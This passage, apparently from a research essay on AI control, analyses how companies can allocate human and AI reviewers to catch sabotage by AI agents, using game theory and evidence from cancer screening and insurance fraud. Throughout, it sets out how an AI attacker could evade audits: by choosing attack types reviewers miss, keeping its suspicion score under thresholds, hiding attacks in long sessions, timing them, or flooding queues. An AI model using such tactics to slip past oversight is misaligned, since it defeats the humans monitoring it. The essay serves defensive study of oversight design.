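| Three reviewers, majority decides | 34% | 65% | 0.7% |

A majority vote of three reviewers has a recall of 3r² − 2r³, which is lower than r whenever r is below 50%. If most reviewers miss most attacks, the main effect of voting is to overrule the one person who noticed. With the earlier mix of easy and hard attacks, a majority of three catches 97% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones. Average recall stays at 50%, but one reviewer alone would have caught 10% of the hard attacks, which are the ones a careful saboteur would choose.

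Arbitration brings in a third person only when two reviewers disagree. If that person is an ordinary reviewer who decides independently, arbitration gives the same outcomes as a majority vote of three but takes far fewer reviews, since only about one harmless action in ten would need a third. Real arbiters usually know that someone has objected, and often why, which should make them considerably better than an ordinary third reviewer.

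Breast screening gives an idea of how many false alarms a second reviewer adds for each extra detection. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, either reader could have a woman called back. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842. The first reader called back 3.8 healthy women for each cancer found, while the second reader added 6.5 for each additional cancer.

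English centres arbitrate instead, and call back fewer women than either reader would. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women, first readers wanted to call back 9.6% of those attending for the first time, and second readers 8.9%. After arbitration, the centres called back 7.5%.

Arbitration seems to work well in cancer screening. In Cooper and colleagues' data, where second readers could not see the first reader's decision, double reading with arbitration found 9% more cancers than the first reader alone and called back 28% fewer healthy women. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of arbitration, because the first reader got no credit for any cancer they spotted but arbiters wrongly dismissed.

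The Dutch researchers whose work Cooper and colleagues discuss estimated more directly how many cancers arbitration would miss, by asking a third reader to settle past disagreements. With blind double reading, arbitration would have cut the call-back rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also the share of cancers found from 83% to 76%. In Oslo, 3,794 women had at least one suspicious score, and 938 were called back after a consensus meeting. At least one reader had given a suspicious score to 15 of the 51 women who later turned out to have cancer. Some of those readers may have been worried about something other than the cancer, but probably not all of them.

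How often arbitration matters depends on how often reviewers disagree. An experienced team in Dundee disagreed about only 36 of 4,654 mammograms (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024, *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*). Arbiters called back 16 of these patients, and four had cancer. The 4,654 second readings therefore added at most four cancer detections, and fewer if the first reader had spotted some of the four. A less experienced team disagreed about 92 of 3,738 mammograms.

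For audits, missing an attack is usually much worse than investigating a harmless action, so one objection should be enough to trigger a careful follow-up. But follow-ups take reviewer time. Suppose each one takes 24 minutes of the same 40-hour week and always reaches the right answer, and reviewers object to 5% of harmless actions under every plan. In the running example, breadth then catches 33% of attacks, redundancy 44% and depth 51%. Depth loses the least to follow-ups because it produces about five false alarms a week, while the other two plans produce about 20 each.

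A company could save time by calling in a second reviewer only when the first is unsure. As *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out about AI judges, this depends on the first judge recognising which cases need another opinion. It would not help with the first reviewer's blind spots, because a reviewer who sees nothing odd in an attack has no reason to ask for help.

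### When to stop adding reviewers

The overlap between existing reviewers limits what another one can add. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses the example of an invented conference where three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 submitted papers. Human experts accept 120 of the 200, and 90 of those were each picked by only one reviewer. On average, each reviewer therefore found 30 good papers that the other two missed. A fourth reviewer of the same kind should add at most 30, because it has to find papers that three reviewers missed instead of two.

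Experts could instead check a random sample of the 800 papers that nobody picked. If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, at least 150 of those 800 are good, and a sample of 192 would include at least 36 good ones on average. But that sample would use nearly all of a budget of 200 expert reviews, whereas adding a fourth reviewer requires expert checks only of that reviewer's new picks. Attacks are also far rarer than good papers, so random checks of unaudited actions would usually find none.

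The limit on what another reviewer can add is still useful, because a company can calculate it from planted attacks. In the earlier example, two reviewers found 12 and 10 attacks, with six in common. Only one reviewer found each of the other ten, so a third similar reviewer should add no more than about five. In Oslo, 52 of the cancers were found by only one of the two readers of ordinary mammograms, so a third such reader could be expected to add at most 26. By comparison, tomosynthesis found 55 cancers that both readers had missed.

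## When the attacker anticipates the reviewers' errors

The comparisons so far assume a fixed attack, whose place in the queue and difficulty don't change when the company changes its audits. But an AI agent that understood the audits could choose an attack that reviewers seldom open or seldom recognise. A plan that works well against fixed attacks can do very badly against such an agent.

### Audit games

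*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models auditing as a game between an auditor and a possible rule-breaker, such as a hospital and an employee who might snoop in patients' records. As in Liu and Shen's model, the auditor announces a plan and the attacker then chooses the target with the best expected payoff. The auditor has time to audit only one of n targets, and the plan gives the probability of auditing each. The choice is random because an attacker who could predict the audited target would pick another. The auditor also sets a punishment, but harsh punishments hurt the auditor too, because they create a fearful workplace.

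In this model too, an audit of an attacked target always catches the attacker. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several auditors who can each handle only some targets; a manager, for example, might audit only direct reports. An auditor who can handle a target still never misses an attack on it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* lists imperfect verification as an open problem.

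Imperfect recall lowers the attacker's risk of being caught from q to qr, where q is coverage and r is recall. To catch attacks on a target with probability d, the auditor therefore needs coverage of d/r. Each percentage point of detection takes 1.25 points of coverage at a recall of 0.8 and five points at a recall of 0.2.

### When audits deter an attack

Suppose an attacker gains G if reviewers miss the attack and loses P if they catch it. The expected payoff is

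(1 − qr) × G − qr × P

An attacker who gets nothing by behaving well has no reason to attack once this falls to zero, which happens when

q ≥ G / (r × (G + P))

If r is below G/(G + P), even auditing every action wouldn't deter the attack. For example, if the attacker would lose three times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, reviewers must catch at least 25% of attacks to deter it. Reviewers with 50% recall can do this by auditing half the actions, but reviewers with 20% recall would fall short even if they audited every action.

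This gives long reviews and second reviewers an advantage that average catch rates don't show. Two reviewers who each catch 20% of attacks, and whose misses are independent, together catch 36% of the attacks they both audit. That is enough to deter this attacker, while single reviews of the same length never could.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same condition for applicants who fake information. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than being accepted. Faking has an expected cost of 0.3 when the chance of detection is 5%, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

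A 20% chance of detection is enough to make the credential, the honest alternative, the better choice, whereas deterrence would take a 40% chance if the credential weren't available. An AI agent that can get much of what it wants through ordinary work should likewise be easier to deter than one that can get it only by attacking.

### Two types of attack

Suppose half the actions in a queue are of type A, such as copying data, and half are of type B, such as changing the code of an experiment. Reviewers can tell the types apart at a glance. They recognise 80% of the type A attacks they audit but only 20% of the type B attacks. They have time to audit half the queue, so the fraction of type A actions they audit and the fraction of type B actions they audit add up to 1.

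| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Caught if both types are equally common | Caught if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0% |

If attacks are fixed and the two types are equally common, the company should audit only type A, because each audit there is four times as likely to catch an attack. An attacker who knows this will use type B and never get caught. The best plan against such an attacker is to spend 80% of the audits on type B, which reviewers are worse at recognising, and 20% on type A, so that attacks of either type are equally likely to be caught.

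*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) studies a general version of this problem, in which the chance of finding a hidden item depends on the place, as when a police dog may work better in one warehouse than in another. With one inspection and one hidden item, both sides should choose each place with a probability proportional to 1/r, where r is the chance that an inspection there finds the item. For recalls of 0.8 and 0.2, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the attacker also chooses type B 80% of the time.

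A company that tested its reviewers with equal numbers of planted A and B attacks would therefore overestimate their recall. The test would show an average recall of 50%, but against an attacker who chose well, reviewers would recognise only about 24% of the attacks they audited, because nearly all of those would be of type B.

Once reviewers audit every type B action and a quarter of type A actions, they catch 20% of attacks whichever type the attacker chooses. Auditing more type A actions doesn't raise this guaranteed rate, because the attacker can choose type B. Further hours are better used on longer reviews of type B actions or on second reviewers for them.

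Training reviewers on the attacks they miss most often would also help. If they have time to audit half the queue, raising recall on type B from 20% to 40% increases the guaranteed catch rate from 16% to 27%, while raising recall on type A from 80% to 100% increases it only to 17%.

The split also depends on how much the attacker gains from each type. Suppose a successful type A attack gains the attacker 2, a successful type B attack gains 1, and an attacker who is caught loses 3 either way. The best plan then assigns 37.5% of the audits to type A. Reviewers catch 30% of type A attacks and 12.5% of type B attacks, so the attacker's expected payoff is the same for both. An attacker faces the same choice when deciding whether to give up some gain for better concealment.

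Attackers also have reason to prefer actions that take a long time to review. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) studies a hider who picks one of several places and tries to make the search last as long as possible. A good rule for the hider is to choose each place with a probability proportional to t/r, where t is the time one search takes. If a type B audit took 24 minutes and a type A audit took six, an attacker following this rule would choose type B 94% of the time.

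Clarkson and Lin tested this rule on randomly generated games in which recall ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. In 95% of them, the search was at most 1.8% shorter than under the best hiding strategy. In 3,001 of the 3,049 two-place games where the rule wasn't quite optimal, the hider did better by choosing the place where a failed search ruled out less per minute more often than the rule prescribed. An AI agent could apply the same idea by hiding an attack in a session that takes reviewers a long time to understand.

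### Whether attackers can tell what reviewers will miss

These results assume that the attacker knows which attacks reviewers are bad at recognising. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about this. In the study, one human researcher played the part of a sabotaging AI. The researcher first carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach wrong conclusions, using 33 methods of sabotage in all.

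Twenty-five auditors examined the records and had 90 minutes for each. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, so the rarity of sabotage can't explain their misses. When an audit of a sabotaged record was paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged record was more suspicious only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 51% after 30 minutes, but the data are too sparse to show that the extra hour helped. Auditors fully identified the method of sabotage in 17% of 155 opportunities.

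Before seeing any results, the saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch. The correlation between these ratings and how much the auditors identified was 0.53. In the two attacks the saboteur rated hardest to catch, no auditor, human or AI, identified any part of the sabotage. The auditors were no less suspicious of those records, but they couldn't say what was wrong with them.

Two attacks are very few, and a single saboteur made all the ratings. The saboteur also knew the honest results, which a real attacker might not. Still, the saboteur made these predictions without seeing how the auditors had done on earlier records. Shenoy and colleagues also asked nine AI models to predict the human auditors' success from the sabotaged record and a description of the sabotage. The models' correlations ranged from about zero to 0.71, and three models did better than the saboteur. An AI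 attacker may therefore have a fair idea of what human reviewers will miss, even if the company never publishes its recall.

### What happens to breadth, depth and redundancy

An attacker may also be able to move its attack down the queue by making it look less suspicious to the monitor. In the running example, depth never catches an attacker who can keep the attack out of the top 100.

| Plan | Attack placed as the example assumes | Attacker chooses any place in the queue |
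|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Depth | 51.9% | 0% |
| Redundancy | 50.6% | 0% |
| Best division of time by suspicion score | 54.5% | 0% |
| 24 minutes each for 100 actions drawn at random | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 minutes for every action, 12 more for each of the top 100 | 51.7% | 22.1% |

Breadth gives the best guarantee because it can catch an attack anywhere in the queue. But the plan in the last row seems the most attractive, because it does almost as well as depth if the attack is where the monitor's scores indicate, and still catches more than a fifth of attacks if the attacker can place them freely. The zeros are somewhat too pessimistic, since few attackers could control their score so precisely.

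These results depend on reviewers finding something in the first few minutes. If every audit needs three minutes of start-up time, the short reviews in the last row find nothing. The best audit length is then 10.6 minutes. If the company picks actions at random, audits of that length guarantee catching 26.6% of attacks, more than breadth does. A mixed plan could spend half the hours on 12-minute audits of the top 100 actions and the other half on 10.6-minute audits of a random selection from the rest. It would catch about 39% of attacks placed as the example assumes and guarantee catching about 18% against an attacker who can choose any place. Long reviews can therefore still work against an attacker who knows the plan, as long as some cover actions the attacker can't predict.

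### Reviewers with different weaknesses

Differences between reviewers are much more valuable when the attacker can choose the attack type. Suppose there are two pairs of reviewers in the two-type example. In each pair, both reviewers audit every action, and their misses are independent within each type. In the first pair, both reviewers have a recall of 80% on type A and 20% on type B. In the second pair, one reviewer has these recalls and the other has the reverse.

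| Pair | Type A caught | Type B caught | Both types equally common | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile | 96% | 36% | 66% | 36% |
| Opposite profiles | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

All these reviewers have the same average recall of 50%. The mixed pair catches 18 percentage points more than the matched pair when attacks are fixed. The gap grows to 48 points when the attacker chooses the attack, because the mixed pair has no weak spot to target.

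However, reviewing every action twice takes four times as many hours as the example allows. With the original budget, pairs with opposite profiles could cover only a quarter of the queue, which would guarantee a 21% chance of catching an attack. Reviewers with different weaknesses are more useful here if each audited action gets only one review. Sending type A actions to the reviewer who is good at type A, and type B actions to the other, would guarantee 40%. Even if nobody could tell the types apart in advance, assigning each audited action to one of the two reviewers at random would guarantee 25%.

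The sabotage experiment offers some evidence that people and AI models have different weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two sabotage methods that no human auditor found even in part, and the human auditors fully identified one that none of the nine AI auditors found. Taking the better of two human audits for each method raised the average identification score from 22% to 34%, counting a partial identification as half. That is a useful gain, but it assumes someone can tell which diagnosis is correct when two auditors disagree.

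### An attacker who chooses the moment

Game theorists have studied missed detections for decades in work on inspection, much of it about arms control and environmental rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing. An ordinary test uses noisy data to decide whether a hypothesis is true, but in an inspection game another party may have deliberately broken the rules and manipulated the data to hide it.

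Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, model an inspector who can make one secret check on a factory during a fixed period that ends with a perfect inspection. The check misses a violation with probability β and raises a false alarm with probability α. The factory's manager chooses when to start polluting, and the damage grows the longer the pollution goes undetected.

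With a perfect check and best play on both sides, the pollution goes undetected for an average of 37% of the period. According to their formula, a recall of 60% raises this to 55%. The manager also starts polluting right at the beginning 55% of the time instead of 37%.

False alarms matter much less in this model. A false alarm rate of 5% adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the undetected time when recall is 60%. They do harm because the manager learns from a false alarm that the inspector has used the only check and that it is safe to start polluting at once. Something similar could happen in an AI company if agents could see which actions had led to an investigation and work out how much reviewing time was left. This is a reason to hide audits from the agents.

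In this model, every violation is equally likely to be missed, so the manager chooses when to break the rules but not how easy the violation is to recognise. An AI agent could choose both, and might start a hard-to-recognise attack when reviewers are busiest.

### Whether to keep recall secret

A result in McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* seems to contradict the two-type example. In their model, an inspector sends dogs, scanners and officers to places where smugglers may have hidden goods. Both sides have optimal strategies that don't depend on the detection rates of these tools, and the inspector gains nothing by hiding those rates.

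This is because each detection rate in this model depends on the inspector's tool, not on what the smuggler hides. An inspector can rotate the tools among equally attractive places so that every place has the same average detection rate. Suppose one reviewer recognises 90% of attacks of any type and another recognises 50%. If the company assigns them at random, average recall is 70% for every type of attack. Knowing that one reviewer is better doesn't help an attacker who can't tell which reviewer will get the action.

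In the two-type example, recall depends on the attack, so an attacker who knows this can choose type B. Among real reviewers, some are probably better than others, and some attacks are probably harder for all of them to catch. Random assignment prevents the attacker from exploiting differences between reviewers, but not weaknesses they all share.

A company could try to keep its reviewers' weaknesses secret and audit only type A. This catches 40% of attacks if the attacker doesn't know which type is harder to recognise and picks one at random, but none if the attacker knows. The cautious plan, with coverage of 0.2 and 0.8, catches 16% in both cases. Relying on secrecy therefore catches more attacks on average only if the chance that the attacker knows is below 60%. Given how well the saboteur and some AI models predicted the auditors' failures, it seems risky to assume the chance is that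 low.

Blocki and colleagues reject this kind of secrecy for audits, just as computer security experts reject "security through obscurity". An audit plan should still work when the attacker knows it. But the company must keep the results of the random draw secret. It should also be careful with the details of planted attacks that reviewers missed, since these are close to a set of instructions for an attacker. Average recall for a broad range of attacks, which is roughly what GovAI wants companies to publish, reveals much less.

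*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether AI operators have removed data from their models. It assumes that the auditor and the operator choose without seeing each other's decisions, because unannounced audits are common. Bahamondes and Dahan point out that when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, neither side can benefit from seeing the other's probabilities. Announcing the audit probabilities therefore makes no difference to a company that has already chosen the best ones. A company that hasn't worked out the best plan is more vulnerable to an attacker who can observe its habits.

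### Whether the auditor can commit

Audit games assume that the auditor will carry out the announced plan. Successful deterrence makes this harder, because audits find nothing when nobody attacks, and the company is then tempted to give the reviewers other work.

Suppose an audit costs c, catching an attack is worth V to the company, and the company audits only when it expects this to pay. If an action is an attack with probability a, an audit pays only if a × r × V is at least c. Without a binding commitment, the two sides settle where the company is indifferent, at

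a = c / (r × V)

If catching an attack is worth 100 times the cost of an audit, 2% of actions are attacks when recall is 50%, and 5% when it is 20%. A harsher penalty for getting caught lets the company audit less but doesn't change the rate of attacks, because the attacker's loss doesn't appear in the formula. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits its answers.

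A company that can commit to a level of coverage does better, since it can hold coverage just above the level that deters the attacker. *Statistical criteria for sequential inspector-leadership games* (1992) argues that when inspectors announce their procedures in advance, the other side will comply under reasonable assumptions. A fixed audit budget partly commits the company, because it has already set the hours aside. Using a program to draw some of the actions to audit at random would make it harder for managers to drop audits that seem pointless.

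Neither measure guarantees that reviewers will read carefully when attacks are rare, and lower recall weakens deterrence just as lower coverage does. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* discusses hidden random reviews of unflagged outputs, which expose errors that an auditor missed. It also discusses earlier research that tested monitors with deliberately induced violations. The planted attacks that a company uses to measure recall could also encourage reviewers to read carefully.

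### Whether an AI system would weigh the penalty

Deterrence also requires that the attacker has something to lose. An employee can lose a job or go to prison. A company that catches an AI system can shut it down, retrain it or restrict its access, but this prospect deters the system only if it has goals that those measures would frustrate and takes the risk into account. Nobody has established how far this is true of current models.

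The loss from being caught could vary enormously. A single caught attack might lead a company to withdraw every copy of a model, and a model that cared about its long-term goals might then hold back even if detection were unlikely. If the loss were nine times the gain from success, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But audits of internal agents usually happen after the action. If an attack could succeed before anyone responded, or leave the company unable to respond, P would be close to zero and hardly any audit plan could deter the model.

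A company can also apply penalties in training, which makes the penalised behaviour less common even if the prospect of a penalty wouldn't deter the model. But reviewers can penalise only what they recognise. In the two-type example, training on their verdicts would discourage type A attacks much more than type B attacks, and might produce a model that tends to choose the attacks its reviewers miss.

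An attacker that has to succeed many times is more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and finds 80% of the problems in those controls. The chance of finding a given problem is 32% in one year and 69% over three. With the 16% guarantee from the two-type example, an attacker who made ten separate attacks would have an 83% chance of being caught at least once. These calculations assume that each audit is an independent chance to catch the problem. If reviewers can't recognise a particular kind of attack at all, repeating it doesn't make the attacker more likely to be caught.

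### Planning for the worst case

If a company can't rely on deterrence, it can assume that the attack will happen and choose the plan with the highest catch rate for the attacker's best option. That plan has coverage of 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing it doesn't require estimates of G or P, which would be little more than guesses for an AI system. According to the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities when inspectors presume that a violation will take place. Estimates of what each side wants are needed only when the aim is to deter.

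There are good objections to planning this way. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions games in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, because both sides want to avoid false alarms and the inspected party may choose to obey the rules. The plan can also catch far fewer attacks than an alternative if the attacker is less clever than assumed. Against equally common attacks, it catches 16%, while another plan would catch 40%. A company that mainly worries about careless agents, or about attackers who know little about its reviewers, should spend more of its review hours where they catch the most.

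The guarantee also covers only the types of attack on the company's list. Adding a third type with a recall of 10% to the two-type example, without adding audits, would lower the guarantee from 16% to about 6%. If reviewers never recognised the third type, the guarantee would be zero. In the sabotage experiment, 13 of the 33 methods were not fully identified even after Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI audit. No division of reviewer-hours can protect against attacks like these, so some of the budget may be better spent on finding out what they are and how to recognise them.

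## Which way the audit threshold should move as recall falls

Suppose a company audits actions whose probability of attack is above a threshold, p. It assumed that its reviewers recognise nearly every attack they audit, but then learns from planted attacks that they recognise only half. It could lower p so that reviewers see more of the queue, or raise p so that they concentrate on the most suspicious actions. Either can be right, depending on what limits the number of audits and on whether attackers respond to the risk of getting caught.

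### A fixed number of audits

Suppose reviewers can audit exactly N actions and have the same recall r for every attack. If action i has probability pᵢ of being an attack, auditing it catches an attack with probability pᵢ × r. Halving r halves this probability for every action, so the N most suspicious actions are still the best ones to audit, and the threshold doesn't change.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove a more general result about when an AI classifier should hand cases to a person who also makes mistakes. If the person can review only k cases, the classifier should hand over the k cases where review reduces expected loss the most. Each further review then reduces expected loss by no more than the one before. When recall is uniform and every missed attack is equally harmful, this puts actions in the same order as ranking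 them by suspicion.

### A price for each audit

Now suppose the company can buy as many audits as it likes at a cost of c each, and a missed attack costs L. An audit prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth buying when

p > c / (r × L)

If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as an audit, the audit threshold is 0.1% at a recall of 1, 0.2% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.1. The threshold rises as recall falls because each audit prevents less harm for the same price, so fewer actions are worth auditing even though more attacks are getting through.

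Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a similar threshold, θ / (κ × K), for people who check AI-written drafts. θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, κ is the rate at which reviewing finds errors, and K is the loss if an error escapes. When reviewing is less effective, κ falls and the threshold rises.

In their model, the threshold θ depends on how busy the reviewers are, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. In one numerical example, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows. Reviewers then skip drafts they would have checked before, even though more drafts need checking. An attacker could cause this by filling the queue with harmless actions that look suspicious.

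*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a different rule. It assumes that a reviewed item still contains an error with probability r_H, however reliable the item was before the review. Reviewing is then worthwhile only if the initial chance of an error is above r_H + c/L. With r_H at 5% and c/L at 0.1%, the threshold is 5.1%. This rule suits reviewers who edit items and can introduce errors. A reviewer who can only clear an action or object to it can't turn a harmless action into an attack, so c/(rL) is the better rule for audits, at least before accounting for false alarms.

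Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers respond to the cost of checking in roughly this way. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against company accounts with a tool that showed one line at a time. In almost every review it looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the break-even point set by the costs in its instructions. Partial checks were useful, since one lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The model used partial checks too little, though this did little harm in that task.

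### Fixed hours and audits of any length

When the total hours are fixed but audits can be any length, the best threshold depends on how quickly reviewers find attacks. In the running example, a reviewer takes 12 minutes to reach 63% recall, which is the time constant of the recall curve. The table shows the best division of the 2,400 minutes if reviewers work twice as fast or half as fast. The threshold in each row is m from the rule for dividing time by suspicion, the level below which an action gets no time.

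| Time constant | Recall after 6 minutes | Threshold | Actions audited | Minutes for each action | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 63% | 0.07% | All 400 | 13.0 (top 100), 6.4 (next 100), 2.3 (rest) | 72.6% |
| 12 minutes | 39% | 0.13% | Top 200 | 18.6 (top 100), 5.4 (next 100) | 54.5% |
| 24 minutes | 22% | 0.22% | Top 100 | 24.0 | 37.9% |

Fast reviewers soon find most attacks in the top 100 actions, so their time is better spent further down the queue. Slow reviewers are still making progress on the top 100 after 24 minutes. At that point, each of these actions has a 0.22% chance of being an attack they have missed, which is higher than the 0.2% chance for an unread action in the next group.

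Setting the threshold slightly wrong only slightly reduces the share of attacks caught here. If reviewers were half as fast as expected and the company kept the plan in the middle row, it would catch 36.4% of attacks instead of 37.9%. If they were twice as fast, it would catch 69.2% instead of 72.6%.

But recall can also fall in ways that leave the threshold where it is or lower it. A ceiling on recall that is the same for every action doesn't change the best division of time. And if reviewers work as fast as before but stop finding anything after 12 minutes, perhaps because the remaining attacks need knowledge they don't have, the time beyond 12 minutes is better used on other actions.

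Suppose the company tests its reviewers with 18.6-minute audits and finds that recall has fallen from 79% to 63%. If the reviewers have become slower throughout, the threshold should rise from 0.13% to 0.18%. If they instead stop finding attacks after 12 minutes, the threshold should fall to 0.09%. The plan then again covers the whole queue, although the bottom half gets only a little over a minute per action. The company therefore can't determine which way to move the threshold from recall at one audit length, and needs to test audits of several lengths.

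### Audits that have to deter

If audits are meant to deter attacks, lower recall calls for more audits. Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, an attacker who gains 1 from success and loses 4 if caught holds back only when coverage is at least 0.2/r, where r is recall. Required coverage is 20% at a recall of 1, 40% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.2. The audit threshold should therefore fall as recall falls, until reviewers audit every action at a recall of 0.2.

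Below a recall of 0.2, no amount of coverage deters this attacker. Audits then help only by catching attacks, so the price rule applies again and the threshold should jump back up.

A well-known model of fraud detection leads to the same formula. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, study a firm that has to choose how sensitive its fraud-detection software should be. As van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, restate the solution, the firm investigates every alarm and nothing else. It makes the software just sensitive enough that the share of frauds that trigger an alarm equals the benefit of fraud divided by the penalty. (The penalty here includes the loss of the benefit, so it is 5 in the example above and the share is 20%.)

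In this model, investigating a fraud always exposes it. If an investigation did so only with probability r, the software would have to flag 1/r times as many frauds to deter fraud equally well. More sensitive software also flags more honest users, and once deterrence works, every alarm is false. The firm is better off giving up on deterrence if investigating these false alarms costs more than the fraud would.

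Van Binsbergen and Marx also correct the original proof. In equilibrium, the user is indifferent between fraud and honesty, and chooses honesty. If the firm overestimated its investigators' recall even slightly, the user would prefer fraud, so a firm that relies on deterrence should leave a margin for error in its recall estimate.

### Whether the attack rate is fixed

The price rule treats the probability of attack as fixed, while the deterrence rule assumes that audits affect it. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan call these the decision-theory and game-theory approaches. They find that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detection software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. This can fail to hold when the two sides choose at the same time and the two approaches recommend similar settings. Game theory requires estimates of what each user stands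 to gain and lose, whereas decision theory requires only the probability of fraud, which is easier to estimate.

Van Binsbergen and Marx think this contrast is exaggerated. When one side moves first and the other has a single best response, a decision analyst who includes that response among the inputs reaches the same answer as a game theorist. That seems right, so the disagreement is less about method than about whether changing the audits will change the attack rate.

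In a textbook game, a firm decides whether to inspect a worker without committing to a plan in advance. Halving recall doubles the rate of shirking, as in the previous section's game without commitment, but it also doubles the rate of inspection, for example from 20% to 40%. The probability of shirking that justifies an inspection rises, as the price rule predicts, yet the firm inspects more often because there is more shirking to find.

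### Red flags in insurance claims

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) shows that an insurer should rank claims by how strongly their warning signs point to fraud, investigate every claim above a cutoff and pay the rest. This is called a "red flags strategy" in the paper. A limited investigation budget changes the cutoff but not the form of the rule.

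One application of the model used car insurance claims at a large European company, where about 8% of claims were fraudulent. The average claim cost €1,284 and an investigation cost €280. Thirteen warning signs, such as falsified documents or pressure for a quick settlement, gave 8,192 possible combinations. Ignoring deterrence, the best policy was to investigate claims whose combination of signs was at least about 3.2 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. The insurer would then investigate 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones, and save about €21 million of the €51 million it was losing to fraud.

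The model assumes that an investigation always settles whether a claim is fraudulent. At the cutoff, a claim has about a 22% chance of being fraudulent (€280 divided by €1,284). If investigators recognised only half of the frauds they examined, the cutoff under the price rule would double to 44%, and the warning signs would have to be about 8.9 times as common among frauds as among honest claims. If the insurer kept the old cutoff at that recall, its savings would shrink from €21 million to about €4 million. It would lose money if recall fell below about 38%.

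Deterrence moves the cutoff the other way. Dionne and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects the investigation to lose money, because investigating them discourages other people from cheating. They conclude that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre or pay investigators the same bonus for every fraud they catch, since a flat bonus would lead them to neglect the kinds of claim where fraud is harder to find. An AI company that judged its reviewers by attacks caught per hour could create the same problem.

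In their calculations, the fraud rate falls gradually as detection improves, in proportion to (1 − d)^γ. Here d is the probability of detection, and a higher γ means that people respond more strongly to it. Adding imperfect recall to this formula shows how the two effects combine. With coverage q, detection is r × q. If the cost of auditing the frauds themselves is small enough to ignore, the value of a little more coverage is proportional to

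r × (1 − rq)^γ

The r in front reflects that each audit catches less when recall is low. The other factor grows as recall falls, because weaker detection leaves more frauds to catch and deter. The second effect is stronger when detection is above 1/(1 + γ).

Suppose γ, which measures how strongly attackers respond to detection, is 3, and the company audits 80% of attacks. With perfect recall, 80% detection already deters more than 99% of potential attackers, so further audits add little. At a recall of 0.5, extra coverage is worth 13.5 times as much as it is with perfect recall, so the threshold should be lower. The value of extra coverage peaks at a recall of about 0.31. Below that, the threshold should rise as recall falls. If attackers don't respond to detection, γ is zero, and lower recall only makes each audit less likely to catch an attack, so the threshold should rise whenever recall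 falls.

### Thresholds that an attacker can anticipate

An attacker who can control the suspicion score can avoid a fixed cutoff by keeping the score below it. Dionne and colleagues' fixed rule for insurers avoids this problem because claimants can't fully control the warning signs, so a person filing a false claim can't know whether it will be investigated. The rule still works if some people can hide some of the signs, provided the signs remain informative. If an AI agent could predict its own score, however, the company would have to make the audits themselves random.

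*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) combines random audits with warnings to hospital employees who open patients' records. When an employee makes a suspicious request to open a record, the system may warn them that the request could be audited, and they can then withdraw it. At the end of each day, officials audit some of the resulting alerts within a fixed budget. In tests on more than 26,000 real alerts, the auditor did better with well-chosen warnings than with none.

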